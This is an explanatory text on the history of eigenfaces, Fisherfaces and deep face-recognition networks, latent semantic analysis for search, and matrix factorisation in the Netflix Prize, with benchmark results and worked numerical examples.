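Turk and Pentland photographed 16 people in every combination of three head orientations, three head sizes and three lighting conditions. With copies of these 432 photographs at six resolutions, the database had more than 2,500 images. For each run they trained the system on 16 images, one per person, all taken in the same conditions. They kept seven eigenfaces and had the system assign every image in the database to one of the 16 people.

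The system was right on average about 96% of the time when lighting changed, 85% when orientation changed and 64% when size changed. Changes of size reduce accuracy most because a larger head moves almost every feature onto different pixels. These averages may be somewhat too high, because the graphs in the article include the training images, which the system always got right. If the averages include them too, and they make up a third of the images, then 64% overall means only about 46% on heads whose size differed from the training images.

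A stricter threshold reduces errors but makes the system reject more faces as unknown. To make no mistakes, the system had to reject 19% of the images when the lighting varied, 39% when the orientation varied and 60% when the size varied. With the rejection rate fixed at 20%, it was right 100%, 94% and 74% of the time, respectively. A rejection matters little in a television box, which can try again half a second later, but a lock that rejected its owner one time in five would be annoying.

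The researchers also built a working version that watched part of a room and recognised faces two or three times a second. It still relied on some hand-written rules. To find a head, it looked for movement and assumed, for example, that the head was the small blob above a larger one.

Turk and Pentland acknowledged that the background made up a significant part of the images in their experiments, and that their analysis did not separate it from the face. Some of the 96% may therefore come from hair, clothes or whatever was behind each person. To reduce this effect, Turk and Pentland suggested fading out the edges of each picture. A problem like this is fairly easy to find in an eigenface model, since anyone can display the eigenfaces and see how much of the pattern lies outside the face. They can also rebuild a face from its weights to see what the program has kept. Even so, an individual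 eigenface may not match anything a person would name.

Turk and Pentland described a linear neural network that does the same calculation. Each unit in its middle layer has one eigenface as its incoming weights, so the eigenface is a picture of what the unit computes. Such pictures are generally not available when a network has many layers with non-linear steps between them.

### Lighting and Fisherfaces

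If a brighter lamp adds 20 to every pixel of Bea's photograph, its values become 115, 115, 105, 105, the same as Ann's. The program will identify Bea as Ann, at a distance of zero.

Real lighting is more complicated, but it causes the same problem. Principal component analysis picks out the largest variation, whatever its cause. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997) explain in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* that changing the lighting or viewpoint nearly always alters a picture of a face more than changing the person does. So when the lighting varies across a collection, the leading components mostly describe the lighting.

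A common remedy was to drop the first three components. There is some reason to choose three, because three numbers describe the direction and strength of a distant light, and every possible picture of a matte surface without shadows, seen from a fixed position under such a light, is a mixture of three pictures. But the leading components can also carry information about identity. In the four-pixel example, dropping the brightness eigenface removes the effect of the lamp, but it also removes the only difference between Ann and Bea, who both have a weight of 10 on the other eigenface.

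Belhumeur and his colleagues used the names attached to the photographs instead. Their Fisherfaces apply a technique that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936 for classifying species. It looks for directions w that make this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{w^{T}S_B\,w}{w^{T}S_W\,w}$$

The numerator measures how far apart the averages of different people lie along w, and the denominator measures how much photographs of the same person spread out along it. A direction that mainly captures differences in lighting has a large denominator, so the method avoids it. Eigenfaces instead maximise the sum of the two spreads.

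Each photograph has far more pixels than the collection has photographs, so in many directions pictures of the same person don't differ at all, and computing the ratio there would mean dividing by zero. The researchers therefore first used principal component analysis to reduce the N photographs of c people to N − c dimensions, then looked for Fisher's directions within those. There are at most c − 1 of Fisher's directions, so 16 people give at most 15.

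The researchers compared five procedures. Correlation compares the pixels directly, after evening out brightness and contrast. The linear subspace method stores three basis pictures for each person and checks how well a mixture of them fits the new photograph. They trained the procedures on Harvard pictures of five people lit almost from the front, then tested them on pictures with the light 45° to the side or above. The Yale tests used ten photographs of each of 16 people, with different lighting and expressions, with and without glasses. The researchers held out one photograph at a time and identified it using the rest. The table gives the percentage of errors.

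| Method | Harvard, light at 45° | Yale, close crop | Yale, full face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 33.9 | 23.9 | 20.0 |
| Eigenfaces | 41.5 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| Eigenfaces without the first three | 27.7 | 15.3 | 10.8 |
| Linear subspace | 9.2 | 21.6 | 15.6 |
| Fisherfaces | 4.6 | 7.3 | 0.6 |

Eigenfaces did about as well as direct pixel comparison (correlation) on the Yale pictures and worse on the Harvard ones. This is to be expected, because keeping all the components gives the same answers as correlation, and keeping fewer discards information. Eigenfaces had the advantage of needing less storage and running faster.

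The 0.6% error rate for Fisherfaces is a single mistake in 160 photographs. It depends on the outline of the head, which helped a great deal because everyone sat in front of a simple background and kept the same hairstyle. Belhumeur and colleagues expected much higher error rates if the background or hairstyle had varied, perhaps even higher than with the close crop. They made no claim about larger databases.

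Another test shows more directly what labels contribute. Both methods were used to classify 36 photographs by whether the person was wearing glasses. Eigenfaces had an error rate of 52.6%, about the same as guessing, because its components are the same whatever the question. Fisherfaces uses the labels to fit one direction to this question, which reduced the error rate to 5.3%.

Fisherfaces were more accurate than eigenfaces and no harder to interpret. A Fisherface is still a picture, so the researchers could see that the method gave little weight to the area around the mouth, which changes with expression, and more to the nose, cheeks and brow. However, the method required labelled photographs of each person in a range of conditions.

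### Photographs from the news

All these experiments used people who had sat for the camera. In 2007, researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people taken from news stories. Pose, lighting, age, headgear and background all vary at once. Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) ran eigenfaces on it as a baseline in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. The main test is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and nobody in the test pairs appears in the training data. Guessing is right 50% of the time. Eigenfaces got 60.0%, which is about 2,400 mistakes in 6,000 pairs, and the best system at the time got 73%.

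Eigenfaces fell even further short of what a useful system would need when the task was to name the person. The method correctly identified the person in 12.7% of test photographs from a list of 120 people, compared with 0.8% for guessing. For half of the 120, it got no photographs right in ten runs.

Turk had known from the start that the method could not separate a change of identity from a change of pose, expression or lighting. By 2013 he thought researchers should stop using it even as a baseline, because beating it no longer meant much. Other methods could each handle one kind of variation in the laboratory, but they were difficult to combine. In a later survey, also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues give the example of a method for partly hidden faces. It needs two photographs to line up precisely, so it may fail when the head turns.

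Their survey also describes a system from 2009 that remained partly readable. Kumar and colleagues trained separate classifiers for 65 visible traits, such as gender, age and hair colour, and others for whether part of a face resembled the same part of a reference person's face. They then compared two photographs by their scores. After a correction, the accuracy was about 84.5%. A person could look at two sets of scores and see, for instance, that the program had classified the hair colours as different, without knowing how it had calculated the hair scores.

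The same researchers measured how well people do. People scored 99.2%, helped by already knowing many of the faces, which belonged to celebrities. They scored 97.53% when they saw only a close crop of the face, and 94.27% when the face was hidden and only the hair, body and background remained. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't purely measure face recognition.

### Deep networks

DeepFace, a neural network from a team at Facebook and Tel Aviv University, nearly matched the human score for cropped faces (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014). The team trained its nine layers, with more than 120 million parameters, to name the person in each of 4.4 million Facebook photographs of 4,030 people. To recognise new people, they dropped the final naming layer and used the output of the layer below as a description of the face. In the simplest version, they compared these descriptions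 by cosine similarity.

This simple version was right on 95.92% of the benchmark pairs. Several networks combined, with some further training on the benchmark's own training pairs, reached 97.35%, or about 160 mistakes in 6,000 pairs.

Careful alignment, which Sirovich and Kirby had done with a cross-hair, still accounted for a large part of this result. Before the network received a photograph, other programs located 67 points on the face, fitted them to a three-dimensional model of a head that the researchers had marked by hand, and warped the picture so that the face looked straight ahead. Without any alignment, the network's accuracy fell to 87.9%. When a simple classifier using standard hand-designed features replaced the network but the alignment was kept, accuracy was 91.4%.

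The amount of data also mattered. When the researchers kept all the people but only a tenth of the photographs, the error rate on their own naming test rose from 8.7% to 20.7%. They argued that older methods such as principal component analysis can benefit only so much from very large collections. A system with seven eigenfaces, for example, still has only seven fixed pictures to work with, however many photographs are used to calculate them.

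Taigman and colleagues describe the earliest layers of DeepFace as detecting simple edges and textures. More than 95% of the parameters are in later layers, which combine the earlier results through repeated non-linear steps, and Taigman and colleagues do not say what the individual units in these layers represent. A person can subtract one set of eigenface weights from another and display the difference as a picture, but DeepFace's description of a face has no such direct translation back into pixels.

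At Google, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network on the comparison itself. Each training example is a triplet, with two photographs of one person, a and p, and a photograph n of somebody else. The network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers written f(a), f(p) and f(n), and training adjusts the parameters until

$$\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2+\alpha<\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2$$

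The margin α, set to 0.2, determines how much closer together the two pictures of the same person must be than the pictures of different people. Most random triplets already meet this requirement and contribute nothing to training, so the program has to search for difficult ones. If it always picks the most difficult, the network can collapse early in training and give every face the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues therefore chose negatives that were further away than the matching photograph but still inside the margin.

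FaceNet's training set contained between 100 and 200 million photographs of about 8 million people. With an extra face detector to position the faces, FaceNet scored 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, making around 22 mistakes in 6,000 pairs. The benchmark's label was wrong in at least five of those, so it could measure little further improvement. FaceNet scored 98.87% without the extra detector, which means that it needed far less help with alignment than DeepFace.

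FaceNet compares faces much as eigenfaces do, by turning each photograph into a short list of numbers and measuring distances between lists. An eigenface weight is the dot product of the photograph with a picture that anyone can look at, but the larger FaceNet network calculates each of its 128 numbers through 22 layers. The training rule depends only on distances, which would stay the same if all the embeddings were rotated together. The rule therefore gives none of the 128 numbers a meaning of its own, whereas principal components at least come in a definite order. Schroff and colleagues treat the network as "a black box" when they explain their training method.

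The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to whether people can interpret it. Two FaceNet networks had comparable accuracy, one with 140 million parameters and the other with 7.5 million, and neither is readable. Seven eigenfaces for 128 × 128 photographs contain about 115,000 numbers, but people can view those numbers as seven pictures.

### Searching millions of faces

Deciding whether two photographs match is much easier than finding one person among millions. *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, the benchmark's home page, warns that performance on pairs is a poor guide to performance in a search. On Google's own harder test set, FaceNet accepted 87.9% of matching pairs at a setting that wrongly accepted one non-matching pair in 1,000. At that setting, a search through 1.6 million faces would return about 1,600 wrong people.

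The US standards agency NIST tests how well programs submitted by companies perform searches of this kind. In a 2019 report, NIST attributed recent gains in accuracy to deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, and compared the change to an "industrial revolution". Programs had become much better at handling poor lighting and awkward poses. A few could match a side view to a database of frontal photographs almost as accurately as the best programs of about 2010 could match one frontal photograph to another. Eigenfaces had been limited to roughly frontal views.

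By July 2024, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people in the database. Its threshold was set so that one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database produced a false match. The following year, Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithms consistent performance in NIST tests* gave the company ROC's miss rate as just under "0.001 percent" in a search of 1.6 million faces. This probably should be 0.1%, because NIST normally reports these rates as proportions. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports that the French company Idemia says it came first in most of the search scenarios in the latest round, from August 2026.

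These rates describe NIST's photographs and thresholds, and police or shops may use much worse pictures and act on weaker matches. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States involving a mistaken face match, as of March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, so people could discover the mistake without understanding the program.

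## How does latent semantic analysis find related texts that share no words?

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) applies much the same mathematics as eigenfaces to a table of word counts instead of pixels. Its inventors wanted to improve search engines, which mostly returned documents containing the words the searcher had typed. Such searches can miss far more than people realise. *Improving the retrieval of information from external sources* (Dumais, 1991) describes a 1985 study in which two lawyers and a search specialist searched 40,000 documents for material relevant to a case. They stopped when they thought they had found 75% of it, but they had found only 20%.

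In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) attribute much of the failure of keyword search to vocabulary. Two people naming the same familiar object choose the same main keyword less than 20% of the time, so a searcher and an author will often use different words for the same thing. A word can also have several meanings, so a search for "chip" may return articles about both electronics and snacks. Adding synonyms from a thesaurus helps find documents that the original search missed, but the synonyms have other meanings too, so the search also returns more irrelevant documents.

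Deerwester and colleagues treated the words in a document as a small sample of the words its author could have used. Suppose 100 documents contain "access", and 95 of them also contain "retrieval". The other five probably lack "retrieval" only by chance, so a search for that word should return them too. LSA makes such estimates for every word and document at once.

### From word counts to a ranking

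The method starts with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each document. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the document, and word order plays no part. In their tests, the researchers left out 439 very common words and any word that occurred in only one document. They then applied a singular value decomposition (SVD) to the table, X, and kept only the largest factors, about 100 of them:

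$$X \approx T S D^{T}$$

T has a row of numbers for each word, D has a row for each document, and S holds the singular values. One reason for choosing SVD was that it gives words and documents positions in the same space. A query can then go into that space too, at the centroid (the average position) of its words. The program then ranks the documents by their cosine with the query, as the Smart retrieval system does. If q is the column of word counts for the query and d is a document's row of D, written as a column, the score is

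$$\cos\left(T^{T}q,\; S d\right)$$

The product Tᵀq adds up the positions of the query's words instead of averaging them, which doesn't change the cosine.

### Nine titles and one query

Deerwester and colleagues illustrated the method with the titles of nine technical reports. Five are about how people use computers (c1 to c5) and four are about graph theory, the mathematics of networks (m1 to m4). Twelve words occur in more than one title. The query is "human computer interaction", but "interaction" is not among the twelve, so only "human" and "computer" count.

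The table compares ordinary word matching with LSA using two factors. The cosines follow from the word counts and the decomposition in the article.

| Title | Indexed words | Cosine, word matching | Cosine, two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | human, interface, computer | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| c2 | survey, user, computer, system, response, time | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| c3 | EPS, user, interface, system | 0 | 1.00 |
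| c4 | system (twice), human, EPS | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| c5 | user, response, time | 0 | 0.91 |
| m1 | trees | 0 | −0.12 |
| m2 | graph, trees | 0 | −0.11 |
| m3 | graph, minors, trees | 0 | −0.10 |
| m4 | graph, minors, survey | 0 | 0.05 |

Word matching misses c3, "The EPS user interface management system", and c5, which is about user-perceived response times. LSA gives both titles a cosine above 0.9 with the query, while the graph-theory titles have cosines near zero.

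In the two-factor space, "human" is at (0.22, −0.11) and "computer" is at (0.24, 0.04), which add up to (0.46, −0.07). The row of D for c3 is (0.46, −0.13), and multiplying it by the singular values, 3.34 and 2.54, gives (1.54, −0.33). This vector and the sum for the two words both point almost straight along the first axis, slightly downwards, so their cosine is nearly 1.

The example is tidier than real text, because the researchers picked titles and words for which two factors would be enough.

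### Why dropping factors helps

The match depends on discarding information. If the program kept all nine factors, they would reproduce the original table exactly, and c3 would have a cosine of zero again.

With two factors, each word and each title gets only two numbers. The first factor has its largest weights on "system" and "user", and the second on "graph", "trees" and "minors". "Human" occurs in just two titles, too few for a factor of its own, so the words around it largely determine its position. "Human" appears with "system" and "EPS" in c4, and "user" appears with the same two words in c3, so "human" and "user" end up close together, with a cosine of about 0.89, although no title contains both.

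The smaller factors capture what sets individual titles apart. The fourth, for instance, has a weight of −0.95 on c1 and no more than 0.27 on any other title. It mostly reflects c1's use of "human", "interface" and "computer" without "user" or "system". Dropping it makes c1 look more like the other titles about computers.

Multiplying the two-factor matrices back together gives an estimate for every cell of the table. The estimate for "human" in c3 is 0.38, although the word does not occur there. "Trees" does not occur in m4, but its estimate is 0.66 because m4 contains "graph" and "minors". An estimate can also be lower than the actual count. "Survey" occurs once in m4, but its estimate there is only 0.42. Deerwester and colleagues wanted the estimates to differ from the counts because they believed that some of the zeros and ones in the table were wrong.

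They described the discarded part as noise, but the two factors they kept account for only about 57% of the sum of squares in the table of titles. The share can be even lower in a real collection. In *Taking a New Look at the Latent Semantic Analysis Approach*, Jessup and Martin (2005) got their best results on a set of medical abstracts with 100 factors, and their figures imply that these accounted for about 38% of the sum of squares. They concluded that LSA must be doing more than removing noise. The nine titles suggest that it also discards real differences between documents, which happen not to matter for most searches.

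### Words with more than one meaning

LSA gives each word a single position. For a word with several meanings, such as "bank", this is a weighted average of the positions those meanings would have had separately, and it may not be close to any of them. Other words in the query can pull the search towards the right meaning, but this only partly solves the problem. Word matching at least keeps a word's meanings separate from those of other words.

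The word "survey" has this problem in the nine titles. It means the same thing in c2 and m4, but those titles are about different subjects, so the word's position is about halfway between the two groups. A search for "survey" alone ranks m4 first and c2 sixth, below c5 and all the other graph-theory titles, even though only c2 and m4 contain the word.

### The first two tests

Search researchers usually report recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search returns, and precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant. Going further down a ranked list raises recall but usually lowers precision. Deerwester and colleagues averaged precision over nine levels of recall.

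The first test collection, MED, has 1,033 medical abstracts, 30 queries, and a list of the relevant abstracts for each query. LSA had a mean precision of .51, compared with .45 for word matching on the same table. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 30. The gain was greatest at high recall, where the search has to find the last few relevant abstracts, which often have unfamiliar wording. At the lowest levels of recall, LSA did no better than word matching, since almost any method can find a few abstracts that contain the query's words.

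The researchers warned that MED might make their method look better than it was. As far as they could tell, somebody had built the collection by running thorough keyword searches for the 30 queries and pooling the results. The abstracts would then fall into unusually separate groups, which suits LSA. But a collection built this way contains no documents that lack all the keywords, which favours word matching. The researchers also chose the number of factors that scored best on these same 30 queries, which probably raised LSA's score a little.

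LSA had no advantage on the second collection, CISI, which has 1,460 information science abstracts and 35 queries. Both methods had a mean precision of .11. Smart scored .14, apparently because it reduces words to their stems, so that "retrieve" and "retrieval" count as one word. When the researchers gave LSA the stemmed words, it also scored .14. In theory LSA should group such words without stemming, but a collection this small may not contain enough examples. The researchers suspected that vague queries and mistaken relevance judgements had lowered every method's scores, though they had little direct evidence.

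Dumais later tested LSA on five collections, including these two, with a formula that gives less weight to words that occur in many documents. LSA was about 20% better than word matching on average, ranging from no better to 30% better. The weighting formula improved results by about 40% over raw counts, a larger gain than LSA's.

These averages don't show whether the gains come from documents that share no words with the query, but Jessup and Martin checked this on MED. Of the 696 pairs of a query and a relevant abstract, 100 shared no words except function words such as "the" and "of". On average, LSA moved the abstracts in those 100 pairs up the ranking by 188 places and the other relevant abstracts by less than one. This is good evidence that LSA does what its inventors intended. However, the abstracts in those 100 pairs covered on average only 20% of the distance to the top, so many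 still ranked low.

Jessup and Martin also confirmed that MED was unusually favourable. At the point where a search had found half the relevant documents, 100 factors raised precision from 50% to 69% on MED, and from 17% to 21% on abstracts about cystic fibrosis. Precision fell from 18% to 17% on articles from *Time* magazine.

### Three-quarters of a million documents

In the early 1990s the US standards agency NIST began the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which tested search methods on much larger collections. In *Latent Semantic Indexing (LSI) and TREC-2*, Dumais reports a trial of LSA, which search researchers usually call LSI, on about 742,000 documents. The full table was too big to decompose in time, so she computed 199 factors from a random sample of 70,000 documents, then placed each of the others at the weighted sum of the positions of its words.

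LSA had an average precision of .25, and Smart had .30 with the same word counts. The comparison was unfair to LSA. A labelling error had spoiled the results Dumais originally submitted, so the judges never saw many of the documents that the corrected run returned, and unjudged documents count as irrelevant. When she included only judged documents, LSA was slightly ahead, at .379 to .370. That comparison may be too generous to LSA, since it also leaves out any irrelevant documents that only LSA had ranked highly.

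The TREC queries were long, averaging 51 different words, so most relevant documents already shared some of them. When Dumais used summaries averaging 11 words, LSA's lead grew to 16%. This fits the results on MED, where LSA helped most when the query and the document had few words in common. The abstract of her report for the following year, in NIST's *Proceedings* (1994), describes small advantages for LSA even with the long queries. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, put the improvement at 5%.

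LSA was also slow. A word-matching engine can use an index to go straight to the documents that contain a query's words. In LSA nearly every document has a non-zero value on every factor, so the program had to compare each query with all 742,000 documents, which took about ten minutes on one workstation. LSA's errors were also hard to diagnose. Most of the irrelevant documents that it ranked highly were on the right general subject but missed some detail of the request. Dumais could not tell why the program had returned about 20% of these irrelevant documents.

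Dumais (2004) wrote in the review *Latent Semantic Analysis* that the reasons for the uneven results were still unclear. Other researchers had found an advantage on MED, but they found one on the large and varied collection from the sixth TREC only after adjusting the lengths of the word vectors. People still found uses for the method. Bradford's *Lessons Learned from 20 Years of Implementing LSI Applications* draws on 63 projects between 1999 and 2019, the later ones with hundreds of millions of documents.

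### A vocabulary test

The positions that LSA gives to words can also be used to compare their meanings. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, applied LSA to 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students. They used up to the first 2,000 characters of each of 30,473 articles and kept about 300 factors. They then tested the program on 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which many foreign applicants to American universities take. Each question gives a word and asks which of four others is closest in meaning. The program chose the word whose position had the highest cosine with that of the given word.

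LSA scored 64.4%. A large sample of applicants from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on the same questions, which Landauer and Dumais had heard was good enough for many universities. Guessing would give 25%. After a correction that sets a guesser's expected score to zero, LSA scored 52.5%, compared with 16% for cosines computed from the word counts without dimension reduction.

The near-exact match with the applicants is partly luck. With only 80 questions, a score five points higher or lower on a similar test would not be surprising. Landauer and Dumais also tried many different numbers of factors and reported the best result. In *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy* (2005), Freitag, Blume and colleagues thought the test too short to compare methods reliably and generated a similar one with thousands of questions.

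Landauer and Dumais were mainly interested in how children learn words. American schoolchildren of about twelve learn 10 to 15 new words a day. Lessons account for less than one of these, and studies of what children learn from the passages they read suggest fewer than three more. LSA may explain the rest. Each new passage changes the positions of words throughout the space, so reading about gears and cars can improve the position of "brakes" even if the passage never mentions brakes. Landauer and Dumais estimated that LSA improved about as much per paragraph as children do, and that most of its improvement on a word came from passages that didn't contain it.

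Their cautious interpretation was that the patterns of words in ordinary text contain much of the information needed to answer vocabulary questions. Their more radical one was that people learn in a similar way, and not only about words. The radical interpretation conflicts with the view of linguists such as Noam Chomsky, who argue that children hear too little language to learn it without specific inborn knowledge. LSA has no such knowledge and no input from sight or hearing.

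The evidence supports the cautious interpretation much better. A multiple-choice synonym test covers a small part of knowing a language, and a program that ignores word order provides little evidence about how children learn grammar, which is central to Chomsky's argument. Landauer and Dumais accepted that a program could solve the same problem as a person, from the same data, in a different way. They did find some similarity in the mistakes, since the wrong answers to which LSA gave high cosines tended to be the ones that students chose, with a correlation of .44. But they proposed only that the brain does something with roughly the same effect as an SVD, and they left open what that might be.

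*An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) still presented LSA as both a theory and a method. Deerwester and colleagues had made a more modest claim in their 1990 article, explaining in a footnote that by "semantic structure" they meant only the correlations in how words appear across documents.

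## How did matrix factorisation come to lead the Netflix Prize, and what did recommenders become afterwards?

Latent semantic analysis starts from a table with no blanks, because a word missing from a document has a count of zero, but a table of film ratings is mostly blank. If Joe has not rated *Titanic*, he might love it or hate it, and a recommender has to estimate which. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every film a short list of numbers, fitted only to the ratings people have given. It became the leading method for predicting ratings during the Netflix Prize.

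### A table that is 99% blank

Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, announced the contest in 2006, offering $1 million to the first team to reduce the error of its own program, Cinematch, by 10%. It released more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars. Earlier public collections of ratings had been orders of magnitude smaller (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*). The table covered 480,189 customers and 17,770 films (Koren, 2009, *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*), so it had about 8.5 billion cells, of which the customers had filled in little more than 1%.

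To test the predictions, Netflix set aside each customer's last nine ratings, or fewer for people who had rated little, and split them at random into three parts. Teams received the answers for one part, the probe set, to check their progress. They submitted predictions for the other two, the quiz set and the test set. A public leaderboard showed their scores on the quiz set. Netflix kept the test scores secret and used them to choose the winner, so nobody could win by trial and error on the leaderboard. Predicting people's latest ratings is harder than predicting ratings picked at random, because tastes change. Taking the same number from most customers also gave extra weight to people with few ratings, whose tastes are the hardest to estimate.

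The score was the root-mean-square error (RMSE). For N ratings r and predictions r̂, it is

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum (r-\hat r)^2}$$

Squaring makes large mistakes count for more. Two predictions that are each wrong by one star have an RMSE of 1, while one perfect prediction and one that is wrong by two stars have an RMSE of 1.41.

Bell and Koren (2007) showed in *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering* that even simple averages predict ratings fairly well. The first three rows of the table give their results.

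| Prediction | RMSE |
|---|---|
| The average of all ratings, for everyone and every film | 1.1296 |
| Adjusted for how well people like the film | 1.0527 |
| Also adjusted for how generous the user is | 0.9841 |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 |
| Target for the prize | 0.8563 |

Bell and Koren used the probe set, while the last two figures are for the quiz set. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) report in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* that errors on the quiz set are typically about 0.007 lower than on the probe set. The teams were competing to reduce error by less than a tenth of a star.

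### Why an ordinary SVD fails

Bell and Koren point out that the goal of the singular value decomposition (SVD) "is not properly defined" when entries are missing. Earlier recommenders avoided this problem by filling in the missing entries first, which can badly distort the result.

The rank-one table near the start of the report shows how. Its rows are 4, 2, 6; 2, 1, 3; and 6, 3, 9. Suppose the 9 is missing. The other eight numbers still fit the pattern exactly, and the pattern implies a 9. If a program puts a 0 in the blank and computes the best rank-one approximation, its estimate for that cell is about 3.1. It also gets known cells wrong, changing the 4 in the top-left corner to 5.2 and both 6s to about 4.0.

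Filling the missing ratings with averages would distort the result less than filling them with zeros. But the completed Netflix table would still contain more than eighty invented numbers for every real one, and the SVD would give real and invented numbers equal weight.

### Fitting only the known ratings

Matrix factorisation leaves the blanks out of the calculation. It first accounts for biases, meaning that some films tend to get higher ratings than others and some users tend to give higher ratings than others. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating is 3.7 stars, people rate *Titanic* 0.5 above average, and Joe, a harsh critic, rates films 0.3 below average. The baseline prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

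The factors then describe how this user's taste matches this film. Suppose there are two factors, with values (1.0, −0.5) for *Titanic* and (0.4, 0.2) for Joe. The dot product is 1.0 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which raises the prediction to 4.2. In symbols, with μ for the overall average, b for the biases, q for a film's factors and p for a user's, the prediction is

$$\hat r_{ui}=\mu+b_i+b_u+q_i\cdot p_u$$

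Nobody decides in advance what the factors measure. The program looks for the values that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in K}\Big[(r_{ui}-\hat r_{ui})^2+\lambda\big(\lVert p_u\rVert^2+\lVert q_i\rVert^2+b_u^2+b_i^2\big)\Big]$$

K is the set of user–film pairs with a known rating, so blank cells have no influence. The second term, called regularisation, penalises large values. A user with nine ratings and fifty factors has far more adjustable numbers than ratings, so many sets of factors would match all nine ratings perfectly, and most of them would predict the tenth badly. The penalty reduces this problem by keeping a value near zero unless enough ratings support a larger one.

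Koren uses a simple version of this idea for film biases, dividing the total deviation from the average by the number of ratings plus 25. A film with five ratings, each a star above average, gets a bias of 5/30, or 0.17. With a thousand such ratings it would get 0.98.

There are two common ways to minimise the sum. Stochastic gradient descent takes the known ratings one at a time, calculates the error e of the current prediction, and moves the factors a little in the direction that reduces it:

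$$q_i\leftarrow q_i+\gamma\,(e\,p_u-\lambda q_i),\qquad p_u\leftarrow p_u+\gamma\,(e\,q_i-\lambda p_u)$$

If Joe gives *Titanic* 5 stars, the error is 0.8. With a step size γ of 0.1, no regularisation and fixed biases, the film's factors move to (1.032, −0.484) and Joe's to (0.48, 0.16). The dot product is now about 0.42, so the prediction rises from 4.2 to about 4.32. The program goes through all the ratings repeatedly, often about 40 times in Koren's models.

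This one rating also affects other predictions. Joe's predicted rating for a film he has never rated, with factors (1.0, 0), goes up by 0.08. The new factors for *Titanic* change its predicted rating for everyone else.

The other method, alternating least squares, holds all the film factors fixed and solves for the best user factors, then does the reverse, and repeats. Each half is easy to solve. Suppose there is one factor and no penalty, and Joe has rated two films. One has a factor of 2, and he rated it one star above his baseline. The other has a factor of 1, and he rated it at his baseline. The best value for Joe's factor is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/(2² + 1²) = 0.4. Every user's calculation is separate, so many computers can share the work. Stochastic gradient descent is usually simpler and faster on a single machine.

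Neither method has the guarantee that Eckart and Young's theorem gives for a complete table. The objective is not convex when both sets of factors can change, so a program may stop at values that are not the best possible.

Matrix factorisation also has difficulty with new films, because they have no ratings from which to calculate their factors. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. Recommenders that use descriptions of the items avoid this problem. The internet radio service Pandora, for example, paid trained analysts to score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics.

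### How the contest went

Most recommenders at the time used neighbourhood methods. To predict Joe's rating of a film, they take a weighted average of his ratings for similar films, meaning those that other people tend to rate alike. They can also show him those films as the reason for the recommendation. But the usual formula calculates each weight separately. If Joe has rated all three *Lord of the Rings* films, it may count almost the same evidence three times, much as a naive Bayes filter does with "winner" and "prize". Bell and Koren fixed this by fitting the weights together, and reached an RMSE of 0.9086.

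A blog post did much to turn the contest towards factorisation. In "Try This at Home", published on 11 December 2006, a contestant called Simon Funk described how to fit the factors by gradient descent on the known ratings alone. *Netflix Prize* (Green, 2008) explains that the method finds one factor at a time, subtracts what that factor explains, and looks for the next factor in what is left. Funk emphasised that the program was given no film titles, only a hundred million statements such as "user 17538 gives movie 4819 a rating of 3".

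Funk's version had an RMSE of 0.93 on the probe set, against about 0.94 for an early entry that filled in the missing ratings and used a standard SVD. The gain was small, but Rendle and colleagues call the method a breakthrough, and it encouraged many other teams to try factorisation. Over the next few years, contestants reduced the same basic model's RMSE to about 0.90 on the quiz set through better settings and fitting procedures. Even after allowing for the easier quiz set, this tuning achieved about a quarter of the improvement that the prize required.

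Contestants also made the model larger and more complex. Koren and colleagues compared plain factorisation with versions that added biases, then implicit feedback (which films a person chose to rate, whatever rating they gave), then changes over time. Error fell as they added factors to each version, and it was lower in the more complex versions.

Adding more factors soon brought only small gains, though. In one of the time-sensitive models Koren describes, going from 20 factors to 200 reduced the error from 0.8914 to 0.8814, and 500 factors gave 0.8815. The best single model had 2,000 factors and an error of 0.8762, compared with 0.8777 for a version with 200.

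Time mattered because people's standards drift, somebody else in the household may take over the account, and the ratings a person gives on one day tend to cluster around one value. Some of Koren's models therefore gave each user a separate adjustment to every factor for every day on which they rated films. Customers rated films on 40 different days on average, so a model with 200 factors needed almost 4 billion adjustments. That was far more than the number of ratings, so the model would not have worked without regularisation.

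Handling time better also improved the neighbourhood methods, and the best of them reached 0.8870. Factorisation therefore led its main rival by only about 0.01, but that was a lot in this contest, as the leading team needed a year to gain about as much between its first and second progress prizes.

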